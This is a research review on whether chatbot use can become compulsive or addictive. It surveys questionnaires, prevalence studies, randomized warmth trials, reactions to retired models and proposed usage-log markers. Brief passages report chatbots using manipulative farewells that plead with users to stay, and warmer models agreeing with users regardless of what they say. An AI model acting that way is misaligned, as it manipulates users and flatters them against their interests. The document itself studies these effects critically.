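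Shen and colleagues suggest that the widening range of uses may itself be a form of tolerance. They compare it with King and colleagues' finding that gamers rarely spoke of needing more time and instead described changes in what they wanted from a game, such as new items, higher status or the next part of a story. Calling wider use tolerance seems to stretch the term too far, since a person who first asks a chatbot for recipes, then for help with letters, then for advice after a quarrel may simply have found out what it can do. Wider use could still matter because a chatbot that serves many purposes is harder to give up. To find tolerance, a researcher would need to ask users whether the same conversation now affects them less than it once did, and posts written for other purposes rarely include that information.

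### What the questionnaires measure

Vasiliu lists at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use. One of the earliest is the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu and colleagues developed with 1,040 adults in Taiwan. Its 11 items, modeled on the DSM-5 proposal for gaming disorder, cover preoccupation, loss of control and functional impairment. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with each item, and the total score is the sum of the ratings. Vasiliu reports ratings from 1 to 4 and totals from 11 to 55, but 11 ratings of 4 add up to only 44. A five-point scale would fit the totals.

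On a five-point scale, someone who is neutral about all 11 items scores 33. So does someone who strongly agrees with five items, is neutral about one and strongly disagrees with the other five, although this person may have serious trouble stopping. Vasiliu reports no validated cut-off for the ChatGPT scale, only that higher totals mean more severe problems. By contrast, *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* lists a clinical cut-off of 28 out of 56 for the 14-item Compulsive Internet Use Scale. Without a cut-off, researchers can use the ChatGPT scale to show that scores rise with depression or that men score higher than women, as Yu and colleagues did, but not to count how many people have a disorder.

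Other scales can also combine very different questions in one total. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale includes the statement "if unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable." On a 22-item scale used in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, students report whether they have tried to use AI less but never managed it for long, which is a direct question about loss of control. They also report whether they hand over nearly all their academic tasks because AI does them faster and better, which a student could do out of laziness or good sense.

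Dagnino and colleagues found this mixture throughout the 37 studies they reviewed. One study's questionnaire included items on finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT, regarding it as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. Many scales were adapted from questionnaires on other subjects, including smartphones, computers, social media and, in one case, fast food. Dagnino and colleagues therefore compared what each study was meant to examine with what its questions measured. Of the six studies meant to examine emotional dependence, four measured behavioral addiction or compulsive use, one measured a mixture, and only one measured emotional dependence.

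Such mismatches can produce puzzling results. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* reports that students with higher dependence scores were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. If they were using AI to escape, one would expect the opposite. One explanation the paper offers is that its scale picks up worries about being replaced or falling behind, along with insecurity when working without AI. Students with these worries may be busy with their coursework rather than avoiding it.

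The people surveyed are also a narrow group. Over half of the 37 studies recruited college or university students, and 17 took place in China. Dagnino and colleagues warn that links with academic stress, for instance, may partly reflect high-pressure universities. Almost all the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether heavy use leads to distress or distress leads to heavy use.

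### How many people are affected?

Huang and colleagues, whose study Vasiliu summarizes, followed Chinese adolescents over a semester. They surveyed 5,057 students, whose average age was about 13, and later surveyed 3,843 of them again. They classified 17.14% as dependent on AI in the first survey and 24.19% in the second. If both percentages cover only the students who took both surveys, the number classified as dependent rose from about 659 to about 930. If the first percentage also includes the 1,214 students who missed the second survey, part of the increase could be due to differences between the students who dropped out and those who stayed.

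The rise is large, but it is based on scores from five questionnaire items about smartphone addiction, reworded for AI and answered on a scale from 1 to 4. Vasiliu does not say what score counted as dependence. The questions were about AI in general, so a student who relied on it for homework could score highly without ever using a companion chatbot. AI also became more common in daily life during these years, and some students may have passed the cut-off simply because they had begun to use it regularly.

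Students in the study who had more anxiety or depression at the start tended to have higher dependence scores later, but higher dependence scores did not predict worse mental health. Using AI to escape bad feelings or make up for missing company mediated this link, but using it for fun or to get things done did not. These results support the view that distress comes first, at least over one semester. They do not rule out harm to sleep or schoolwork, or harm that takes longer to appear.

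The figure was even higher in a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, where 32.7% showed "addictive patterns." Vasiliu also reports that 65.8% had tried and failed to reduce their use, but it is unclear from the summary whether this means all the students or only those with addictive patterns. If it means all of them, most of the students who had failed to cut down did not show addictive patterns. Because the studies used different scales, cut-offs and samples, we cannot tell whether chatbot problems are more common among these undergraduates than among the Chinese adolescents.

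### The case against "chatbot addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" exists. As Vasiliu summarizes their argument, researchers have not convincingly shown that users lose control, suffer distress or become unable to function, and new scales for ChatGPT addiction belong to a long series of moral panics about technology. Someone who uses a chatbot for hours because it makes work easier has a perhaps bad habit, not a disorder.

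A questionnaire can easily make ordinary behavior look like an addiction. In a parody, *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) took well-known scales for problematic social media use and replaced social media with spending time with friends. They explain in a University of Derby article that they suspected "problematic" Facebook use might just reflect the normal human need for company. When they scored the answers by the usual rules, 69% of people qualified as addicted to their friends.

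The questionnaire also did well on the standard tests of quality. The answers of 807 people fell into three consistent groups of symptoms, and people who answered again four weeks later had similar scores (correlations of 0.72 to 0.86). Scores were related to personality and risk-taking in plausible ways. Researchers offer similar evidence for chatbot scales. Vasiliu reports that the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has good construct validity, high internal consistency and stable scores over time. These tests show that a scale measures something consistently, but not that it measures a disorder, because ordinary fondness for friends can also be measured consistently.

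*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapted a scale of emotional dependence on other people to measure adolescents' dependence on AI. The paper acknowledges that its data included no measure of functional impairment and no usage logs. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg reportedly coined the term "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995 in a set of satirical diagnostic criteria.

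The parody applies especially well to companion chatbots, because users may miss them much as they would miss a friend. But friends get tired, have other plans and go home, which puts some limit on how much even very sociable people socialize, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour. The parody also counts symptoms but does not measure harm, so it gives no reason to dismiss the case of someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to stop and is losing sleep or failing at school as a result.

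### Failed attempts to quit

Shen and colleagues present their findings partly as a reply to Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues. If the objection is that nobody has shown impairment or loss of control, then 63 accounts of conflict with normal functioning and 45 of relapse are relevant evidence. One user described returning to the chatbot after every attempt to take up old hobbies, reinstalling the app whenever they deleted it, and feeling physical pain in their chest when doing anything else. The teenagers' posts describe similar cycles, and the writers often returned to the app when they felt low.

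Nobody verified these accounts, and the researchers searched specifically for people who had already decided that they had a problem. Some writers may exaggerate, and a person who deletes an app out of embarrassment and reinstalls it the next day has not necessarily lost control. But these weaknesses mostly affect estimates of how common the problem is. Only a modest number of the accounts need to be true to show that some people use chatbots compulsively, and it would be strange if nearly all of them were false. Skeptics have a stronger case when they question how common the problem is and whether it deserves its own diagnosis.

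Vasiliu provisionally suggests recognizing problematic use by four core features: loss of control, functional impairment, use of the chatbot to regulate mood, and continued use despite known harm. Mood regulation adds little for companion chatbots, since they are meant to provide emotional support. The other three features describe the most serious forum accounts well and would exclude happy users who have a close bond with a chatbot. They also closely match what most definitions of addiction have in common, so the skeptics could accept them as signs of a problem without accepting a new disorder.

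Clinicians have published only a few detailed cases. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who began talking to a chatbot about her unhappy marriage. Over several months, occasional use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. At first she felt better, and she felt understood. Then she noticed that the chatbot said what she wished her husband would say, and she became convinced that he was secretly writing its messages. Later she believed that it knew her thoughts before she typed them. Doctors ruled out drugs and neurological illness as causes. She recovered over some weeks with antipsychotic medication, better sleep, psychotherapy and less use of the chatbot.

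The harm in this case is much better documented than in any forum post, but its cause is uncertain. The woman was also caring for a frequently ill two-year-old, under pressure to return to a demanding job, and chronically short of sleep. Treuer and Incze note that an emerging psychosis may have drawn her to the chatbot. Her treatments overlapped, so her recovery doesn't show which of them helped. They suggest that her growing use may reflect something like tolerance, but more loneliness or worse insomnia would also have increased it. They don't describe her trying and failing to cut down before treatment, so the case is stronger evidence that intensive chatbot use can accompany a serious illness than that she used the chatbot compulsively.

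## What happens when people use a chatbot for weeks or lose access to it?

Researchers can't separate cause from effect using a single case like that of Treuer and Incze's patient. They can learn more by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and following them for several weeks. The sudden loss of a chatbot provides another kind of evidence, because people who depend on it should react when they lose access.

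### A month of conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to match the census on age, gender and race, and paid them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 finished the month.

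All the chatbots ran on the language model Llama 3.1, but the researchers made some much warmer than others. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a fixed list that made replies warmer when added to these numbers and colder when subtracted. They used five settings from −1 to +1, with about 400 people on each. At +1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user. At −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 the model was unaltered.

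Users can easily override a written instruction to be warm by asking the chatbot to behave differently, so the study altered the model itself, although an instruction would have been simpler. In tests, such requests shifted the warmth of models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the altered model's warmth by less than 0.25 points. Warmer settings also made the altered model more likely to agree with users whatever they said, so participants may have responded partly to agreement.

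The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their health, career or relationships and the other half to debate UK policy. A third random choice determined whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results.

A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to this group or the month-long trial, so comparisons between the two are weaker than comparisons between chatbots within the trial.

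### Liking, wanting and the dose of warmth

The slot machine experiment by Clark and colleagues separated liking an activity from wanting to continue it. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in chatbot users, because someone who wants an activity more while enjoying it less may be becoming dependent on it. To measure liking, they had participants rate the chatbot after every conversation on two scales from 0 to 100, one from "boring" to "engaging" and the other from "dislike" to "like." Their main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, which participants reported each Friday by rating how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

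In the first conversation, the warm chatbots scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from people getting bored with the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from people getting used to the cold chatbots, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per conversation. Participants found warm and cold chatbots equally helpful throughout.

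Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm chatbots. It rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all the chatbots, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues attribute this rise to the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. A jump of 6.4 points in the fourth week, with no change before it, would produce a fitted slope of 1.92. The result therefore fits sadness about an approaching end at least as well as a desire that grows with every conversation.

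Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. People can be sad that a vacation is over without feeling driven to book another. The wish to talk to the chatbot between sessions seems closer to wanting, but the researchers combined it with a question about using the chatbot's information or advice. The warm chatbots scored only 2.7 points higher on this combined measure. They raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in the future by more, 5.8 points out of 100. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this likelihood a month later.

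Engagement, separation distress and interest in future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth. The researchers also scored the warmth of 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as the test model at a setting of 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be near the warmth people find most appealing.

### Saying goodbye

On the last day, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Participants received the same pay either way, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session group. Those who said goodbye had reported more separation distress (65.6 points against 35.9), which suggests that the test measures attachment to some degree.

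Saying goodbye to a chatbot probably also reflects politeness and curiosity. More than a quarter of people said goodbye to a chatbot they had first used less than an hour earlier. Moderately warm chatbots received the most goodbyes, but warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly on average. The coldest chatbot also received many, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may have wondered how such an impersonal system would respond. Almost 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt more negative about it afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other warmth settings.

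### Effects on health

If the participants were becoming dependent in a harmful way, their health would probably suffer. The researchers measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined the answers into two scores. Emotional health was 0.02 standard deviations lower with the warm chatbots than with the cold ones, and social health was 0.05 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence intervals rule out average effects much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood during conversations, though this effect shrank over the month.

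People who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. The personal conversations do not seem to have done damage, because people who had them were no worse off than the single-session group, while those who debated policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations took time from something more useful, though it is not obvious why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health. People who sign up for a month of conversations may also differ from those who sign up for a single session.

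The null results apply to a small dose. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, less than Ruth spent with her chatbot in one evening. The researchers also fixed the amount of use, so the trial could detect attachment but not loss of control, such as chatting until three in the morning or trying and failing to cut down.

### The "dependency" profile

Some individuals can change a lot even when the average changes little, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted the participants into four profiles. They fitted one line to each person's liking ratings and another to their separation distress ratings, then classified the person by whether each line sloped up or down. They regard rising wanting with falling liking as a sign that dependency is forming. The share of people with this profile is 23.0% in one version of the paper and 23.4% in the other. The table gives the full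 breakdown from the version with 23.4%.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| Wanting fell | 12.7% | 19.1% |

Noise alone could produce a share this large. If people's feelings never changed and their ratings varied at random from week to week, each line would be as likely to slope up as down, and a quarter of the participants would fit the dependency profile of rising wanting and falling liking. In the trial, wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two had been unrelated, 29.0% would have fit the profile. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

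The method also counts tiny changes. Someone whose liking slips from 70 to 69 while their sadness at the end of the week rises from 10 to 12 gets the same dependency profile as someone who enjoys the chatbot far less each week but is increasingly desperate to keep it. The trend in wanting is especially unreliable because it is based on at most four weekly ratings. It therefore makes little sense to conclude that almost a quarter of people were becoming dependent.

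The differences between chatbots are better evidence, because random noise should affect every group about equally. Kirk and colleagues express them as a *number needed to harm*, a medical measure of how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be harmed. The number was 20 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones (23 in the other version of the paper). It was 12 for emotional conversations with a warm chatbot compared with policy debates with a cold one (11 in the other version).

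Based on the reported odds ratios, a number needed to harm of 20 for warmth corresponds to about 26% of people with warm chatbots having the profile, compared with 21% of people with cold ones. The combined figure of 12 corresponds to about 26% of people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, compared with 18% of those who debated policy with a cold one. Most people in the first group who had the profile would therefore probably have had it in the second. The effect of topic alone, with a number needed to harm of 28, is less certain because the p-value of 0.037 came from a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.074.

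The gap between the slopes for wanting and liking was also larger in the conditions most like companionship, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations. This suggests that the chatbots did have an effect. But part of that effect may be fading novelty, since the warm chatbots started with higher ratings and had further to fall, and a steeper fall in liking widens the gap even if wanting stays the same. Calling the outcome a harm is also misleading, because the warm chatbots had no measurable effect on health.

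### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

In another large trial, participants chose how much to use the chatbot. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). The nine conditions combined three versions of ChatGPT (text and two styles of voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). Participants had 31,857 conversations, on average a little more than one a day each.

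The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They measured problematic use with the scale by Yu and colleagues, which has no validated cut-off. The heaviest users scored worse on dependence and problematic use and socialized less. OpenAI's separate analysis of conversations on its platform also linked very heavy use to signs of dependence.

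This finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial. Participants were randomly assigned a version of ChatGPT and a type of conversation, but they chose how long to talk. Suppose some of them had just been through a breakup. Random assignment would spread them about evenly over the nine conditions, so comparing the conditions would be fair. But these people may well talk for longer, which would make them more common among heavy users than light users, and they may also score higher for dependence regardless of ChatGPT's effect on them.

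Such differences between people can be large. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, all participants were offered the same number of conversations, yet those who were already heavy users of AI reported 11.4 points more separation distress than those who had rarely or never used it. Having more conversations during the trial cannot explain this gap, so heavy users either differ from other people to begin with or had already changed through earlier use.

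A similar problem affects one of the OpenAI and MIT trial's more encouraging results. People who used a voice version had better emotional well-being than those who used text, once the researchers adjusted for how long each person had talked. But the version may have influenced how long people talked. If voice made shy people talk more, for example, voice users and text users who talked for 20 minutes a day would no longer be comparable. To find out whether heavy use causes dependence, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for instance by giving some people a daily limit.

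A smaller trial, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually hard to give up, at least for people who use one because a study asks them to. The UK trial had no group with a different daily activity, so it can't show whether people would also have become sadder each week about the end of something like word games.

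### Following people who already use companions

People who chose a companion chatbot may react differently from study participants who were assigned one. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, then invited some of these users to talk once a week for four weeks to a new chatbot with no name or personality. In the first week 110 people took part, and 84 remained by the fourth.

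After each conversation, participants answered questions about tolerance and withdrawal, which the researchers had adapted from a Facebook addiction scale. For example, the researchers asked whether participants felt "an urge to use my AI companion more and more" (tolerance) and whether they could imagine becoming restless or troubled if they were not allowed to use it (withdrawal). The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

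| | Own companion | New chatbot, week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.40 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| Withdrawal | 3.50 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.94 |

Neither score rose over the month, but four conversations are too few to show that companions don't cause tolerance. The questions also may not measure tolerance. In the first week, after a single conversation, people gave the new chatbot almost the same tolerance score as the companion they had been using for months, and they could not have developed tolerance to the new one so quickly. People who gave their own companion a high score also tended to give the new chatbot one, so the answers may reflect a general enthusiasm for chatbots or a habit of agreeing with such statements.

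Hwang and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion from their wider set of measures, which is that companionship can develop within a few conversations. Their evidence is that most ratings of the new chatbot moved away from those of people's own companions in the second week and back toward them afterward. However, the people who dropped out may have been those who disliked the new chatbot, which would also have raised the later averages.

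*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer study, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108, about a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all. The study links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people, but it did not assign anyone to keep or give up their companion, so the link may not be causal. The number who quit doesn't show how hard quitting was, and the 743 people who did not return may have included both those who had lost interest and those in the most trouble.

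### When a company changes or retires a chatbot

Companies sometimes take a chatbot away from all its users at once, including those who would never have volunteered to stop. In 2023 Replika's maker removed some of its companions' intimate interactions. Users felt loss and mourning, according to *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026). They could still talk to the app for as long as before, but many felt that their companion had become someone else.

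A larger protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic," and that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 the company announced that it would also end developers' access to the model in February.

Many of the posts collected in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) read like reactions to a death. One person wrote of being in "full grief mode" and regretted not getting to say goodbye to the chatbot, Hugh. The comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) include both grief and more practical complaints. A Japanese user had cried all morning over the loss of a friend, while an English-speaking user found that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

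As with the Reddit posts about addiction, we can't tell from these accounts how many people were affected, and a campaign to bring a model back encourages strong language. In a November 2024 OpenAI survey, before any of this happened, Phang and colleagues found that heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode were slightly more distressed than other users by changes to the model's voice or personality.

### Withdrawal, grief or a lost service

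Kelly and colleagues distinguish grief for a lost companion from reliance on it for daily coping and from use that resembles an addiction, so distress after losing access to a chatbot is not necessarily withdrawal or proof of addiction. They add that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly removes a support service, and that it may be a consumer protection issue. A person can have several of these reactions at once, but a replacement should affect each one differently.

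| Reaction | What the person misses | Would another chatbot help? | What if the person chose to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | the activity or its effect | yes, if it had the same effect | they would still feel it |
| Grief | a particular companion | not much | they might still feel it, but could say goodbye |
| Loss of a useful service | help with a task | yes, if it worked as well | they could arrange a replacement first |

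The protests over GPT-4o look mostly like a mixture of grief and complaints about a lost service. Users who craved conversation with a chatbot could still talk to ChatGPT all day, but many wanted GPT-4o itself back. This doesn't rule out withdrawal. If users craved GPT-4o's warmth, a colder model would be like a weaker dose of a drug, and withdrawal could occur even though the conversations continued.

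Ruth's restless weekend without her chatbot is just as ambiguous. If another company's chatbot had calmed her within minutes, she might have been in withdrawal or needed someone to talk to about an anxious week, but she was not grieving. If she had found other chatbots useless because they did not know her, grief or worry about losing her companion would be more likely.

Old symptoms can also return when people lose access to a chatbot. Kelly and colleagues describe a study of Woebot, a scripted chatbot for cognitive behavioral therapy, in which depression improved over two weeks but returned in some users after the program ended abruptly. They warn that this could reflect a relapse, the loss of support or a treatment whose benefits did not last. To reduce distress, they recommend that providers give users notice and, where possible, phase the chatbot out. This seems sensible whichever reaction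 people have, but it is based mainly on experience with ending human therapy, and nobody has yet established that it works for chatbots.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

A controlled experiment can show how people react to stopping chatbot use without relying on those who choose to post about it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device.

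Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 214 (81%) abstained fully from ChatGPT. In the study of Durham students, only seven of 51 stayed off social media for a week. In the ChatGPT study, however, software blocked access and participants earned an $80 bonus for full compliance, so the difference does not show that ChatGPT is easier to give up than social media.

Going without AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state, but they became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. People who had spent more time on AI each day did not differ from lighter users in how much their loneliness changed.

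Two weeks after the ban ended, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported using AI less than the one-day group, but usage records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference, so people may have overestimated how much they had cut down. More people dropped out of the one-day group before the final survey (26%, compared with 14%), which could have affected the comparison, although a reanalysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results.

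These findings are evidence against a strong, lasting withdrawal syndrome in ordinary ChatGPT users, but they are less informative about a short one. The main analysis of emotional state averaged surveys from the whole two weeks, and the first survey came about three days into the ban, so the analysis could have missed a bad first day or two. Participants also rated their emotional state in short daily surveys, but the paper's main text reports daily results only for socializing and working time. The one-day group also went without AI, so distress that lasted only a day could have occurred in both groups and produced no difference between them.

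The trial provides even less evidence about companion chatbots. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who expected to find two weeks without a chatbot unbearable could have refused, and they are the most likely to experience withdrawal.

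## Which signs of compulsive use can be measured in chatbot logs?

A chatbot provider's usage log contains the time of every message, the length of every session, any payments and settings, and usually the conversation text. Like a gambling operator's records, it does not directly show whether the user has lost control or is being harmed.

Users might reveal the missing facts in their messages, but so far they rarely have. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, searched chats donated by Character.AI and Replika users for 14 behaviors that may indicate excessive emotional reliance, including compulsive return to the chatbot. The coders found one instance of compulsive return in 12,726 user messages, and they agreed less about this behavior than about any other they could assess. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that usage patterns over time and users' own reports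 may capture compulsive use better than text does.

### A marker for each sign

The table gives one or two markers for each sign of addiction. All ten definitions are proposals that still need validation in chatbot users, and cut-offs such as ten minutes are only starting points for testing. The last column lists any related evidence.

| Sign | Proposed marker | Innocent explanation | Related evidence |
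|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | minutes of use per day ÷ 960 (16 waking hours), averaged over four weeks | the person works with the chatbot | total hours say little about harm in games |
| Salience | share of days with a message within 15 minutes of first unlocking the phone | asking about the weather or the day's plans | none cited; needs access to phone data |
| Impaired control | share of the user's goodbyes followed by another message within ten minutes | a forgotten question, or a chatbot that pleaded with them to stay | coders found one case of compulsive return |
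| Impaired control | of the days on which users reach a limit they set themselves, the share on which they continue for at least ten minutes | the limit was too low | specialists accept failed control as a sign of gaming disorder |
| Tolerance | slope of the logarithm of weekly minutes over eight weeks | a project or a vacation | specialists reject tolerance as a sign of gaming disorder |
| Tolerance | number of kinds of task or character used this month, minus the number three months ago | learning what the chatbot can do | Reddit users describe widening use |
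| Withdrawal | attempts to connect during an outage ÷ usual session starts in the same hours | urgent work, or an app that reconnects by itself | none cited |
| Relapse | times per year that the user deletes the app or cancels, then returns within 30 days | a new phone, or saving money | Reddit users describe this cycle |
| Conflict and impairment | share of minutes between midnight and 5 a.m. local time | night shifts, or a new baby | Facebook users with problematic use were more active at night |
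| Conflict and impairment | weeks per quarter with a message saying that chatbot use cost the user sleep, work, study or time with others | fiction or a joke | language models can label such statements, with errors |

The most promising markers record a person's own attempts to stop, by saying goodbye, setting a time limit or deleting the app. Repeated failed attempts come close to the definition of compulsive use. But many people will never set a limit or delete the app, including some who are in serious trouble, so these markers can miss them. Self-exclusion has the same weakness as a marker of problem gambling.

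A quick return after a goodbye may also reflect the chatbot's behavior more than the user's, since manipulative farewells like those De Freitas and colleagues tested can delay an exit. A provider should therefore measure quick returns separately for neutral and manipulative farewells. If users return quickly only after the manipulative ones, the provider should change the chatbot.

How often someone opens a chatbot may be a more informative sign of compulsive use than how long they stay. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) grouped young adults by how dependent on AI they felt and found that the groups differed in how often they used chatbots, but not significantly in session length. This is a reason to count sessions as well as minutes, although people can feel dependent on AI without being unable to stop using it, and the study covered chatbots in general rather than companion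 chatbots specifically.

In the year Ruth had no problems, her log could still have shown the markers for salience, tolerance and withdrawal. A year later, the new evidence in the log would have been sessions lasting until three in the morning and three deletions followed by reinstallations.

### Two identical curves

Suppose a user named Maya spends 200 minutes with a chatbot in one week, and her time then grows by 20% a week. Over eight weeks she spends 200, 240, 288, 346, 415, 498, 597 and 717 minutes. The natural logarithms of these figures lie on a straight line with a slope of ln 1.2, or about 0.18 per week. Real data would be less regular, so the provider would fit the line that comes closest to the points.

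Using logarithms makes it possible to compare proportional growth in light and heavy users. Someone whose weekly use rises from 5 to 18 minutes therefore has the same slope as Maya, while someone who has spent 1,200 minutes every week for a year has a slope of zero. The slope also depends on which eight weeks are chosen, because no one can keep up Maya's rate of growth. At that rate, her use would double every 3.8 weeks and fill all her waking hours by about week 20.

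Suppose Daniel is writing a novel with a chatbot's help and has a deadline at the end of week eight. He works longer as the deadline approaches, and his weekly minutes match Maya's exactly. Weekly minutes alone can't distinguish the two users, but other data in the log might.

| Week eight | Maya | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 40, averaging 18 minutes | 5, averaging 143 minutes |
| Minutes between midnight and 5 a.m. | 250 (35%) | 0 |
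| Daily limit set by the user | 60 minutes, exceeded on six days | none |
| Returns within ten minutes of a goodbye | 12 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Deletions and returns since week one | 2 | 0 |
| Minutes in the following week | 730 | 60 |

Each of Maya's figures could have an innocent explanation. She might work nights or have set an unrealistic limit. Together, they are a reasonable basis for asking her whether something is wrong. Daniel's figures are reassuring but don't rule out a problem, because he may have neglected his job for the novel without ever trying to stop. A label such as "creative writing" wouldn't rule one out either, since many of the people who described themselves on Reddit as addicted were absorbed in role-play and stories.

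The most useful additional data would be users' answers when asked whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and whether they have lost sleep, work or time with other people because of their use. Brief questions also improved detection of gambling problems in the study of Australian bettors.

Even a "minute of use" needs a definition. In their trial, Phang and colleagues counted the time between two messages as use if it was no more than a minute, and otherwise counted 15 seconds. Under this rule, ten messages sent two minutes apart count as two and a half minutes of use, although 18 minutes pass between the first and the last. The rule would badly underestimate Daniel's time if he wrote a long paragraph for each message. A provider could also mistake differences in how users write, or a change in its rule halfway through the eight weeks, for differences in time spent.

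### OpenAI's platform study

Alongside the trial, OpenAI searched the text of more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs, using 25 classifiers (Phang and colleagues). Each classifier uses a language model to label a conversation yes, no or unsure on one question. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and signs of low or high self-esteem. The other 20 look for more specific signs, such as a user seeking emotional support or the chatbot using a pet name. These run only if a related broad classifier returns a yes, which reduced the total to about 36 million classifications, or 12 per conversation.

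Two of the specific classifiers come close to measuring signs of addiction, but both are loosely worded. "Distress from Unavailability" covers frustration or anxiety when the chatbot is down or otherwise fails to serve the user's purpose, so it might flag a programmer annoyed by a wrong answer. "Fear of Addiction" is defined only as the user expressing a fear of addiction, so someone worried about their drinking might trigger it.

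The study focused on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day of the three-month study, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added any new ones to a group they followed until the study ended. About 6,000 people remained after the researchers excluded those who held a fifth or more of their conversations in languages other than English. Heavy users triggered the classifiers more often than a random sample of voice users did, in some cases more than twice as often.

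Even among the heavy users, emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group. Most people triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth of users, the classifiers fired regularly, and for a few people they fired in more than half of conversations. Each classifier had its own ranking of users, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking support. A provider that looked only at averages could miss the users in these top groups.

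To look for change over time, the researchers took users with at least 14 days of activity, calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a given classifier, and fitted a straight line to each person's daily shares. Most lines were flat or sloped down, while a small group had rising lines. This is mildly reassuring, but people joined the study on a day of unusually heavy use, so some decline afterward may just be a return to normal. Because the lines track shares, they also don't show growth in total use. If someone goes from two conversations a day to ten and half are always affectionate, the slope is zero.

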